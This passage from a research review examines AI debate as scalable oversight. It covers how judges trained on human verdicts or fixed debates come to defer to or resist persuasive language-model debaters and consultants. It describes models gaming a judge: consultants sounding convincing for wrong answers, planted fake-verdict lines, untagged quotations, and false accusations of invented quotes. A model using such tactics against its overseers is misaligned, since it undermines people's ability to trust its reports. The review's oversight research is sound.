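Joint training predates debate between language models. In *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics*, Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to judge whether statements such as "Richard Feynman has US nationality" were true. Two agents searched a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and presented chains of facts as arguments. One always argued that the statement was true and the other that it was false. For example, Feynman's home in Queens supported the claim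 that he was American. The judge did not see whom the statement was about, so it had to rely on the arguments.

Hildebrandt and colleagues first trained the judge while the agents stayed fixed, because an untrained judge would have given the agents meaningless rewards. They then alternated between training the judge and training the agents. On one standard dataset, the finished system classified 75.1% of statements correctly, compared with 73.9% for the best competing method. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not track how the judge changed during training or compare it with a frozen judge.

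Hildebrandt and colleagues also gave the judge arguments from only one side. The number of statements it accepted rose by 18.8% with only the arguments for "true" and fell by 70.2% with only the arguments for "false". They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to find evidence for their positions. It also means that a judge trained on two-sided debates did not correct for a missing opponent. Both sides had always been present in training, so nothing had taught it to.

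In their system, the judge's habits may also have shaped the debaters. Many arguments had most of their useful information in the first link of the chain, and the later links seemed irrelevant. Hildebrandt and colleagues suspected that the judge ignored the later links, so the agents had no incentive to improve them. A language-model judge that skims long arguments could plausibly have a similar effect.

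*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the closest later experiment with language models. It trained two small Llama models, a prover and an estimator, together on QuALITY. The prover broke a claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover then picked which one to examine next. A separate, fixed model acted as the final authority and supplied the training labels. Training updated the estimator after every round of debates and the prover after every fifth round.

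The estimator is not quite a debate judge, since the fixed model makes the final decision. It did learn to assess the claims of a prover that was training to expose its errors, but neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behavior barely changed. Larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did not learn reliably either.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged on strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or were uninformative. The training results fit uninformative strategies better. The prover hardly changed, so it cannot have learned much exploitation, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The labels were also noisy, and many subclaims had little connection to the original question. The experiment shows that joint training can fail to get started, but it provides little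 evidence about whether a judge that does learn will come to defer.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which applies debate to detecting scam videos, trains the debaters first and the judge afterwards. It also takes a precaution that joint training could use, splitting the training videos into two halves and having a debater trained on one half write the debates for the other. The judge therefore learns from debates about videos the debater hasn't trained on, as will be the case in use. Radhakrishnan's judge and debaters trained on the same 1,586 questions, so the judge may have learned partly from arguments that its own earlier verdicts had shaped.

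## A judge trained on human verdicts, then fixed while debaters train

If a judge stops learning before its debaters start, any later change in its accuracy must come from the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues at New York University trained their models in this order. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge sided with wrong answers less often. When the same judge heard a single consultant, its accuracy did not improve as the consultant became more skilled, and it probably came to accept more wrong answers.

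### Why the judge needed training

GPT-4-Turbo could already judge debates fairly accurately, but Arnesen and colleagues saw two problems with using it unchanged. The first was poor calibration. A calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, but GPT-4-Turbo was nearly always close to certain. Because the debaters' reward is the judge's confidence, such a judge gives almost the same reward to a good speech and a slightly better one.

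The second was deference. GPT-4-Turbo already agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time before that consultant was trained to persuade it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the strongest consultants had persuaded GPT-4-Turbo more than 90% of the time. Julian Michael, who worked on the new study, called that judge "way too exploitable" in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Such a judge makes consultancy look bad, so debate wins the comparison too easily.

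Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues. The speakers were people or GPT-4 models. Each label recorded the human judge's choice of winner and confidence, from 50% to 100%. Arnesen and colleagues trained one judge on both formats so that a difference between debate and consultancy could not come from using different judges.

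For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the model saw only the first speech, but the label was the human verdict after the third, so it was trained to predict a decision that rested partly on speeches it never saw. Arnesen and colleagues defend this choice by noting that later verdicts were more accurate and that Khan and colleagues had found little benefit from extra rounds.

The instructions for consultancy discouraged deference too. They told the judge that the consultant would be wrong half the time. They also told it to trust only verified quotations and to reject an answer if a consultant with the right answer would have had stronger arguments.

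### What the training changed

The trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts in both formats. The size of the change is clearer in the group's preliminary experiments, which used an earlier version of the judge and one speech per side.

| Measure in the preliminary experiments | Untrained GPT-4-Turbo | After training on human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 74% |
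| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Extra errors caused by two planted tricks | 10 points | 0 points |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the truth, so a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain scores its error rate. The untrained judge was wrong 31% of the time and scored 0.29, which fits a judge that was almost always certain. If the trained judge had reported 74% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.19. It scored 0.17, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when its verdicts were right than when they were wrong.

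The judge had learned to state a winner and a percentage. Surprisingly, the probability it assigned to the winner's name as the next word in its answer was better calibrated than that percentage. Arnesen and colleagues used this probability throughout.

The two planted tricks changed the wording around a speech but not its evidence. In one, the dishonest debater opened and closed its speech by restating the question with its own answer. In the other, the speech ended with a line that imitated the judge's verdict and named the dishonest debater as the winner. Each trick raised the untrained judge's error rate by 10 points, and neither had any effect after training.

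People would rarely fall for a fake verdict at the end of a speech, so a model that imitates them should learn to ignore it. But the experimenters chose these tricks in advance, and a debater in training can try many others, including ones that also work on people.

### What human verdicts teach a judge

The human judge may have picked the wrong answer in about 10% of the training transcripts. How much these errors matter depends on whether they are random.

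Suppose the arguments in a debate make answer A correct with probability $q$, and people mislabel 10% of such debates at random. A model that imitates them perfectly would give A the probability

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

If $q$ is 95%, it reports 86%. It becomes too cautious, but since 50% stays at 50%, its verdicts don't change.

Systematic errors do more damage, even if the overall error rate is still 10%. If people usually believe a debater who confidently quotes a misleading line, the wrong labels will cluster in debates of that kind, and the model will learn to make the same mistake. Sorting the wrong labels by the kind of argument that produced them would show how large this risk was.

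Training the judge on correct answers, as Radhakrishnan did in the joint run, avoids copying human mistakes. The New York group also tried this in preliminary work, but found that training on human verdicts gave better calibration. This is probably because human labels include how sure the person was, which an answer key doesn't.

Another advantage of human verdicts is that people can give them on questions without an answer key, the kind debate is meant to help with. But nobody could measure the error rate of those verdicts, and it would probably exceed 10% on questions hard enough to need debate.

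### How the debaters trained

Arnesen and colleagues built the debater from a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that GradientAI had extended to read up to 262,000 tokens. They used this version because some of the stories are longer than 10,000 tokens. They first fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches. Human debaters wrote 564 of these, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the rest, each chosen as the best of 32 attempts. They also mixed in general instruction-following examples so that the model would keep its ability to follow prompts.

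Each debate had two turns. The debaters first wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then wrote second speeches after reading both openings. The program branched the debate to find out which speeches helped.

1. It picked one debater as the target and had it write two opening speeches, while the opponent wrote one.
2. It built two versions of the debate, one for each of the target's openings.
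3. In each version, the target wrote two second speeches and the opponent wrote one.
4. The judge read the four finished debates and gave its confidence in the target's answer for each.

A second speech's score is the judge's confidence in the one debate that contains it. An opening speech's score is the average confidence across the two debates that begin with it. If one opening leads to confidences of 70% and 60%, it scores 65%, and if the other leads to 50% and 40%, it scores 45%. An opening that leads to a strong reply should therefore score badly, as long as the judge takes the reply into account.

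Each branched debate yields three pairs of speeches to compare. With 1,252 questions and each side taking a turn as the target, that makes 7,512 pairs per iteration. The team ran two iterations. In the second, they started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the pairs from both iterations.

Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to where it started. Standard DPO uses only which response is better, but they also knew by how much from the judge's confidence.

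Take two speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ for the same side of the same debate, with scores $C_0$ and $C_1$. The target for training is a probability that $y_0$ is the better speech,

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $\gamma = 7$ for debate and 10 for consultancy. The two openings in the example differ by 0.20, so $P$ is 80%. If they differed by only 0.02, $P$ would be about 53%. Standard DPO would set it to 100% in both cases.

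The model's own preference comes from how far training has shifted the probability of each speech:

$$P_\theta = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from the starting model, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training minimises

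$$\mathcal{L} = H(P, P_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, $-P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$, which is smallest when the model's preference equals the target. Small differences in confidence therefore have a small effect on the debater, which should limit how much it learns from noise. The second term, with weight $\alpha = 0.005$, is an ordinary fine-tuning loss that makes the better speech $y_w$ more likely. The paper writes this term as $\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which is presumably shorthand, since minimising it literally would make that speech less likely.

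The team also tried the logarithm and the log-odds of the judge's confidence as rewards. Both beat standard DPO, but the resulting debaters won only 41% and 42% of debates against one trained on the plain confidence. With plain confidence, a rise from 50% to 60% earns as much reward as a rise from 89% to 99%, so debaters have less reason to push a confident judge towards certainty than they did under Radhakrishnan's log-odds reward.

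### More accurate with debaters, no better with consultants

Arnesen and colleagues tested the models on 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. They left out questions that appeared in the training transcripts or were about the same story as one that did.

The debaters won more often after training. Their win rate against the average of all saved versions rose from 31% before preference training to 67% after it. Head to head, the final debater beat the starting one 82.5% of the time.

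The judge's accuracy in debates between equal opponents rose by 4 percentage points over the same training, and its false acceptance rate fell by the same amount. This happened without training the debaters on correct answers or the judge on their debates.

The paper reports a p-value below one in a million for the 4-point gain, which is about 17 verdicts on 433 questions. Even if all 17 changed from wrong to right and no other verdict changed, comparing one verdict per question from the first and last models would give a p-value of about 1.5 in 100,000. The test must therefore have used more data, such as verdicts from the versions saved in between, and it doesn't measure how much a second training run might differ. Still, the team trained a separate model for one-turn debates and again found that accuracy rose with skill, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

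Accuracy did not rise with consultants. To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues presented the trained consultants' speeches in three ways. In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's speeches. In ensembled consultancy, it reads the speeches for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two results. In double consultancy, it reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

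The accuracies below are averages over all the saved versions. When the fine-tuned debater could choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one 66% of the time, and the questions where it did so count as easier.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
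| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Averaging the two verdicts cancels any general tendency of the judge to accept or reject what it is told, because that tendency affects both answers equally. Suppose the judge believes the consultant for A with 70% confidence and the consultant for B with 60%. The second verdict gives A 40%, so A averages 55% and wins. This accounts for some of the 4-point difference between single and ensembled consultancy. The rest may come from questions where one side has much better evidence.

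Reading both cases together adds another 3 points, and debate adds 2 more. Debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points on the harder questions but only 0.3 on the easier ones.

The harder questions also help to rule out one form of deference. A debater might argue more convincingly for the answer it would have chosen, and a judge could follow that difference without weighing the evidence. On the harder questions the fine-tuned debater had chosen the wrong answer, so such a judge would be wrong more often than right. The actual judge was right 65.7% of the time. The debater's choice is only a rough guide to what it could infer from the story, because the team had trained it to defend answers, not to pick them. But the judge must have been using something other than the debater's initial preference.

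### How a flat line can hide more false acceptances

The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before preference training. For the final consultant, the paper gives 50% in its results and 52% in its discussion. Accuracy stayed roughly level, so we can estimate how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

That share equals agreement minus accuracy plus one half, as explained in the section on telling deference from judgment. The figures below assume accuracy was 68% throughout.

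| | Consultant before preference training | Final consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consultant | 36% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 54% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18% | 32% |

If we use 52% for the final consultant, the judge accepted 34% of the wrong answers. Either way, the rate nearly doubled. These are estimates, because 68% is an average over all of training. But accuracy would have had to rise by about 14 points to cancel the increase, and the paper found no such trend.

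The judge was too sceptical at first, rejecting 64% of answers when only half were wrong. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the early consultant's speeches differed from the human and GPT-4 speeches in the judge's training data. Some of the shift therefore corrected an earlier bias. But the consultant gained as much for wrong answers as for right ones, as happens when a consultant learns to sound more convincing without becoming more informative.

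Training the judge helped. Khan and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge and saw accuracy fall as consultants became more persuasive. The New York group thinks accuracy stayed flat in its own experiment because its judge was less agreeable. But with more training, the consultant's win rate might have kept rising well above 50%, and accuracy would then have started to fall.

### What the debaters and consultants learned to say

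The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version before preference training. The final consultant used 70% fewer quotations, although results varied so much that the trend was barely significant. It also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

It is a bad sign that the judge, which was instructed to trust only verified quotations, accepted the consultant more often as the number of quotations fell. In one published transcript, about a man who collects dead soldiers from space, the trained consultant put its quotations in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that let the software verify them, and then repeated its speech almost word for word. If the count covers only tagged quotations, part of the drop may be due to this change in formatting. Even then, the judge should have given the untagged quotations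 no credit.

The debaters' extra quotation was sometimes better evidence. One question was how many times Mrs. Perkins runs into an actress called Darling. Before preference training, the debater arguing for "twice" supported the second meeting with a remark about Mrs. Perkins's husband. After training, the debater quoted the sentence in which Darling sits down across from Mrs. Perkins.

Another published debate shows that a debater can quote more text without adding evidence. The question was whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. Both trained debaters quoted the same line, in which he says he needs a wife "for at least a year or two", and drew opposite conclusions from it. The debater arguing for "forever" also quoted, twice, a long passage about the man kicking a broken elevator. The software would verify all of these quotes, even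 though the elevator passage has no bearing on the question.

In the same debate, the other debater accused its opponent of inventing quotations, first in its opening speech, before it could have seen anything the opponent had written. In its second speech, it said the line about the year or two was not in the text, then quoted the same line itself. It was defending the answer that the quotations seem to support, so a judge that believed the accusation might still have reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

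In preliminary experiments with other debaters, the group tested the quality of quotations more directly. They showed GPT-4-Turbo only the quotations from a speech and asked which answer they supported. It identified the speaker's side just 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the debater model. Debaters trained with DPO did slightly better, but the group considered the margin too small to emphasise. This test measures whether a quotation fits the side that used it, so a well-chosen misleading quotation would pass. A better test would compare quotations from honest and dishonest debaters and check whether training widens the gap between them.

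### Does it work on another judge?

Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates under their trained judge with win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They take this as a sign that debaters learned more generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what happened to work on one judge.

That reading is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because it compares versions of a model saved during one training run. If the win rate rises steadily under both judges, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the rise is far smaller under the second judge. The size of the gain under GPT-4o would be more informative.

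The consultants' lower correlation has another possible explanation. If an untrained GPT-4o agrees with most consultants from the start, as GPT-4-Turbo did, a better consultant can't persuade it much more often. The correlation could then be low even if the consultant had learned nothing specific to the trained judge.

OpenAI built both judges, which makes it more plausible that they share a bias, such as a preference for heavy quotation. Human judges would be a more independent check, especially if the experimenters measured whether they reached the correct answer and not just which debater they preferred.

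### Refutation made little difference

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation helped the judge, though Irving and colleagues had based their hopes for debate on it. Double consultancy allows no replies, yet the judge's accuracy came within 2 points of its accuracy with debate. The judge was also as accurate with one-turn debates, which allow no replies either, as with two-turn debates.

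The transcripts show why a judge might gain little from the replies. In the debate about Mrs. Perkins, the opponent replied that the quotation about Darling sitting down across from her described Darling meeting someone else. In the second speech, the first debater repeated that the opponent was wrong but gave no new evidence. The experiment does not show whether the debaters could not refute well or the judge could not use refutations. Inserting replies written by skilled people would help distinguish these explanations.

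An opponent may still be useful during training, even if its replies are not. In a one-turn test, the judge reads one speech for each answer in both debate and double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the speakers were trained. A consultant was rewarded based on the judge's reading of its speech alone, while a debater's speech competed with an opposing one. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every saved debater than with every saved consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final consultant.

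This is the best evidence in the paper that debate changes what models learn to say. A judge may accept an unsupported claim when reading it alone but find it weak next to a quotation. The preliminary experiments, which used older models and mostly best-of-N selection, found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy, so the effect may appear only after substantial training.

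### What later work has confirmed or questioned

The finding about refutation also held in a different setting. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles, untrained judges that could see the whole problem did not do measurably better or worse. The debaters had already finished training, so it remains open whether rebuttals matter during training.

They also suspect that some of the gains in hidden-story experiments come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. The two training experiments fit this suspicion. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted about as much at the end of training as at the beginning, and stronger debaters did not make the judge more accurate. In the New York experiment, quotation nearly doubled and accuracy rose. The experiments differ in many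 other ways, but limiting debaters to a fixed number of quoted words would show how much of the 4-point gain remains.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautions that the result covers only one kind of task, and that researchers at Google DeepMind had not found similar benefits on closed-book questions. He also stresses that making the supervisor more accurate does not yet make the model more truthful. The debaters were trained to defend wrong answers as often as right ones, so nothing in the experiment could have made them prefer the truth.

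Later results also raise doubts about stronger training. The New York debaters went through only two training iterations, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In 2026, reinforcement learning against untrained judges led Kenton and colleagues to think that debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides the strongest later argument for using human verdicts. Its 10 topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and the experimenters balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Model judges without special training became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. When the experimenters gave the models no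 prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

If people use debates better than models do, a model trained to imitate human verdicts might learn some of that skill. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained debaters against only one judge. Repeating the training with an untrained judge, and with one trained on correct answers, would show whether debaters learn to argue differently when the judge has learned from people.

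## Judges trained on arguments from models that do not adapt

When only the judge trains, any change in its accuracy on the same debates must come from its own training. Experiments of this kind suggest that a judge that does not benefit from debates at first can learn to use them. It is less clear what such a judge relies on, and in one case the judge probably learned to ignore the debates.

### Debates with nothing to quote

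The clearest experiment is in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, by Charlie George and his colleagues at Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for research. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question in subjects such as maths, chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, and the debaters argued over that answer and the correct one.

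These debates had no hidden story, so GPT-4o's only advantage over the judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, was that it knew more and reasoned better. The judges had no verified quotations, so they had to assess every claim with what they already knew.

Each debate had three turns. The debaters wrote their openings independently and reasoned in a private scratchpad before each later turn. In some debates, GPT-4o wrote four versions of every turn and another copy picked the best. George fine-tuned each judge on 500 finished debates and their correct answers, and trained a blind judge on the same questions without the debates. The test set had 1,000 questions. He ran each debate twice, with the speaking order swapped, and averaged the results.

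| What the fine-tuned judge read | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate (blind) | 69.20% | 73.0% | 79.80% |
| Debates between copies of the judge's base model | 69.75% | 77.65% | 82.85% |
| Debates between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% | as above |
| The same, with the best of four versions | 75.20% | 79.75% | not reported |

The blind GPT-4o mini judge sided with the wrong answer on 27% of questions, and the one that read GPT-4o's debates did so on 20.75%. George puts the gain at about 6 points for both weak judges, but GPT-3.5 gained that much only with the best-of-four debates. It gained about 4 points with the ordinary ones. That smaller gain is borderline, because its 95% margin of error is also about 4 points if the results of the blind and debate-reading judges are treated as independent. The margin doesn't cover differences between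 training runs.

Without fine-tuning, the GPT-3.5 judge did not beat the blind judge with any of the debaters. The comparison is a little unfair, because the only blind judge George describes was trained on correct answers. Comparing against an untrained blind judge would have separated the effect of the debates from the effect of lacking that training.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a related comparison with an untrained judge and found that debates lowered its accuracy. The judge, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, marked answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. It was right 67.6% of the time on its own, 64.2% after one round of debate between two 7-billion-parameter models, and 66.7% after three rounds. When the larger model supplied background information instead of arguing,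 accuracy rose to 74.9%. The larger model clearly had useful information, but the small judge couldn't extract it from two opposing arguments.

One of Sang and colleagues' examples looks like deference. When asked directly whether organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen, the small judge correctly said no. It said yes after reading a debate in which one side defended "hydrogen". The researchers suspect that the longer text confused the judge, which is also possible.

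Fine-tuning may matter less for better judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading debates without special training, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

### When the debaters are no better than the judge

George's results were mixed when the judge and the debaters were the same model. GPT-3.5 gained half a point, and GPT-4o's gain of about 3 points was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points, about three-quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o's ordinary debates.

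The result for GPT-3.5 makes sense if debaters can only pass on information they have. According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that debate between models without debate training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4o mini result may also fit this explanation, because its debaters could reason in a scratchpad before they replied. If the judge had to answer at once, the debaters could easily have been more accurate than it was, even though they were the same model.

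In that case, some of the gain comes from reading worked-out reasoning, and the opponent may contribute little to it. George could have tested this by training another judge on a single neutral solution from the same model.

### Evidence, or signs of reluctance

As in the joint run, the judges may have learned to spot a debater that doesn't "believe" its own case. This is plausible because, as George lists among the limitations, companies train these models to be helpful and harmless, which may make them worse at defending answers they "know" are false.

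A judge that ruled against whichever side argued half-heartedly would be deferring to GPT-4o's opinion without weighing the arguments, even though both speakers are copies of the same model.

The accuracy figures are compatible with this. GPT-4o was right 79.8% of the time as a blind judge, and GPT-4o mini was right 79.25% and 79.75% of the time when it read GPT-4o's debates. The match could easily be a coincidence. GPT-4o probably does better with a scratchpad than when it answers immediately, and a judge that weighed the arguments well could also have scored near 80%.

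Researchers could easily check whether the judge only learned GPT-4o's opinions by testing it on the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong by itself. A judge that had would usually be wrong on those questions. When Arnesen and colleagues sorted their questions in a similar way, their judge was right about two-thirds of the time on the ones where the debater had chosen the wrong answer. But their debates included quotations from a story, which gave the judge evidence besides the debater's conviction.

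A commenter on George's post wanted the judge to check the facts behind each argument, including whether the cited sources exist and support the point. George agreed that this would be a more interesting setup, but asked why it was necessary for showing that a weak model can supervise a strong one. It isn't needed to show a gain in accuracy, but unless the judge has something to check, it's very hard to tell whether it weighs evidence or recognises reluctance.

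### A judge that stopped listening

George also trained judges on a mixture of debates whose debaters ranged in strength from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. This didn't work, and he presumes the judges eventually learned to ignore the debates.

His explanation is plausible. A GPT-3.5 judge gained half a point from GPT-3.5's debates, so a judge trained on many debates of that quality would gain little from using any of them. With only 500 examples, it may never learn that some debates deserve more trust than others.

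This matters for joint training, where debaters start out weak and improve. A judge that learned early to ignore them might be slow to start using their arguments once they became useful. Radhakrishnan's judge avoided this problem, since its lead over the blind judge grew during training. His debaters could quote a story the judge had never seen, so even a poor debate contained useful text.

George gives no figures for the failed runs. If the judges did ignore the debates, swapping the two speeches between answers would have left their verdicts unchanged, but he doesn't report trying this.

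### Better debates or more familiar ones

George also found that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, which is what supporters of debate hope for.

A commenter suggested that the judge's accuracy might depend on how similar a debate is to its training data rather than on the debaters' skill. The judge was trained on GPT-4o's debates. Debates by GPT-4o mini were less similar to those, and debates by GPT-3.5 less still, so similarity and skill fall together in this set of debaters. The commenter thought the Elo ratings were harder to explain this way and made it seem that the judge was learning something meaningful. Best-of-four selection should have separated skill from similarity, since it improves a debater without changing the model, but it did not raise the debater's Elo rating. George replied that the difference in Elo was not significant.

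George's main answer was that the ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge. He added that one could train a separate judge on each debater's transcripts, plot each judge's accuracy against those ratings, and get roughly the same graph.

The reply answers the objection about ratings, because an untrained judge isn't familiar with any particular debater, so GPT-4o's higher rating can't come from the judge's fine-tuning. But the objection was mainly about accuracy, and the reply's evidence on accuracy is a graph that George describes but doesn't show.

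His published results supply part of that graph, assuming that the GPT-3.5 judge in the equal-capability test had trained on GPT-3.5's debates. That judge would then have been as familiar with GPT-3.5's debates as the other GPT-3.5 judge was with GPT-4o's. Accuracy was 69.75% with GPT-3.5 debating and 73.15% with GPT-4o. The 3.4-point gap favours George but is within the margin of error. With GPT-4o's best-of-four debates, the gap widens to about 5.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

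The reply therefore answers part of the objection, and answering the rest would require training a separate judge for each debater. Even a clean result would leave the problem of reluctance, because a stronger model can more often identify the wrong answer and so has more debates in which it might argue weakly for an answer it has identified as wrong. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called George's results "very preliminary" and said researchers need more evidence.

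### A weak supervisor with a strong student

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak judge to label data for a stronger model. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels can surpass the weak model. They trained Qwen-7B on correct answers together with three-turn debates between copies of Qwen-14B, then used it to label new examples for a student model also built on Qwen-14B.

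| How the weak supervisor trained | Student on SciQ | Student on BoolQ | Student on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without arguments | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| With a single consultant's arguments | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| With debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, separately generated debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| No supervisor, student trained on correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

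These are the student's scores, so they are only indirect evidence of the supervisor's behavior. A fourth dataset, on human preferences, provides even less evidence, because a student trained on its correct labels still scored only 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

The consultancy row is the most informative about deference. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so if the supervisor had believed it, about half the labels would have been wrong and the student would have had almost nothing to learn from. Instead, the student did about as well as it did without any arguments. The supervisor had probably learned to disregard the consultant. That is the right response to a speaker whose choice of side carries no information, unless the speaker's arguments contain useful facts.

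A single supervisor trained on debates improved the student by only 0.2 points on each dataset in the table, and not at all on the fourth. Lang and colleagues report such differences as the share of the gap that the student recovers between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct answers. On SciQ, the weak model scored 90.0%, so the share rose from

$$\frac{91.5-90.0}{93.4-90.0} \approx 44\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{91.7-90.0}{93.4-90.0} = 50\%.$$

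That sounds like much more than 0.2 points.

Most of the improvement came from averaging the labels of four supervisors, each with its own set of debates. Averaging four supervisors that had trained on the same debates helped much less. The supervisor's labels therefore probably depended on how a particular debate went, and averaging reduced the effect of debates in which the wrong side got lucky. Four sets of debates also contain more information than one, which could also explain the improvement.

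Lang and colleagues illustrate the value of rebuttals with a debate about whether electromagnets lift scrap iron. The dishonest debater claims that the magnetic field is too weak for heavy objects. The honest debater replies that electromagnets are used to lift magnetic materials, which only restates its answer. A judge could side with the honest debater only by already knowing the answer or by trusting the debater's tone.

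### Knowing the truth and getting it across

Kenton and colleagues ran two small experiments that separate recognising an error from persuading a judge of it. In both, a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved maths problems, and they trained a critic using the correct answers. In "B-judge", the critic acted as the judge and earned reward for correctly supporting or rejecting a solution. In "B-convince", it earned reward when an untrained, weaker judge reached the correct verdict after reading its comments.

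The critic learned to classify solutions to new problems with performance that Kenton and colleagues call reasonable. It also learned to persuade the judge of the truth, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues plot both reward curves without stating the values, and they warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable.

B-judge shows that a judge can learn from solutions written by a model that doesn't adapt, but not that the judge avoids deferring. Without the judge's false acceptance rate, a high reward could mean only that it accepted most solutions and that most were correct. This judge was also much closer in ability to the solver than the judges in George's experiment were to GPT-4o.

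The failure in B-convince was the opposite of deference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have stuck to its initial assessment, or that its judgments may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. The task also made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after the critic pointed out a real error, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

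The judge's instructions may also have contributed. In the standard debates, the judge's prompt described the critic as "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". If Kenton and colleagues kept that wording in B-convince, it gave the judge a reason to distrust the critic, even though the critic was now rewarded only for leading the judge to the truth.

A judge trained on this critic's comments could learn when to believe them. Kenton and colleagues didn't try this, so the slow progress may be due more to the untrained judge than to any general difficulty in conveying the truth.

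### Nobody is trying to fool these judges

None of the debaters or consultants in these experiments learned from the trained judge's verdicts. George came closest to putting pressure on the judge with best-of-four selection, but GPT-4o chose the speeches by its own preferences. It did so for both sides, so the honest debater's speeches improved too.

If George's judges relied on signs of reluctance, their accuracy would hold up only as long as GPT-4o kept showing them. A debater in training would earn more reward by sounding equally committed whichever answer it defended, so those signs would disappear. An easy test for this weakness would be to have the dishonest debater write many versions of each speech and let the fine-tuned judge pick the most convincing one, while keeping the honest debater's speeches unchanged. If accuracy fell quickly as the number of versions grew, the judge's 6-point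 gain would probably not last against debaters trained to persuade it.

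## Verifiers retrained against provers that try to fool them

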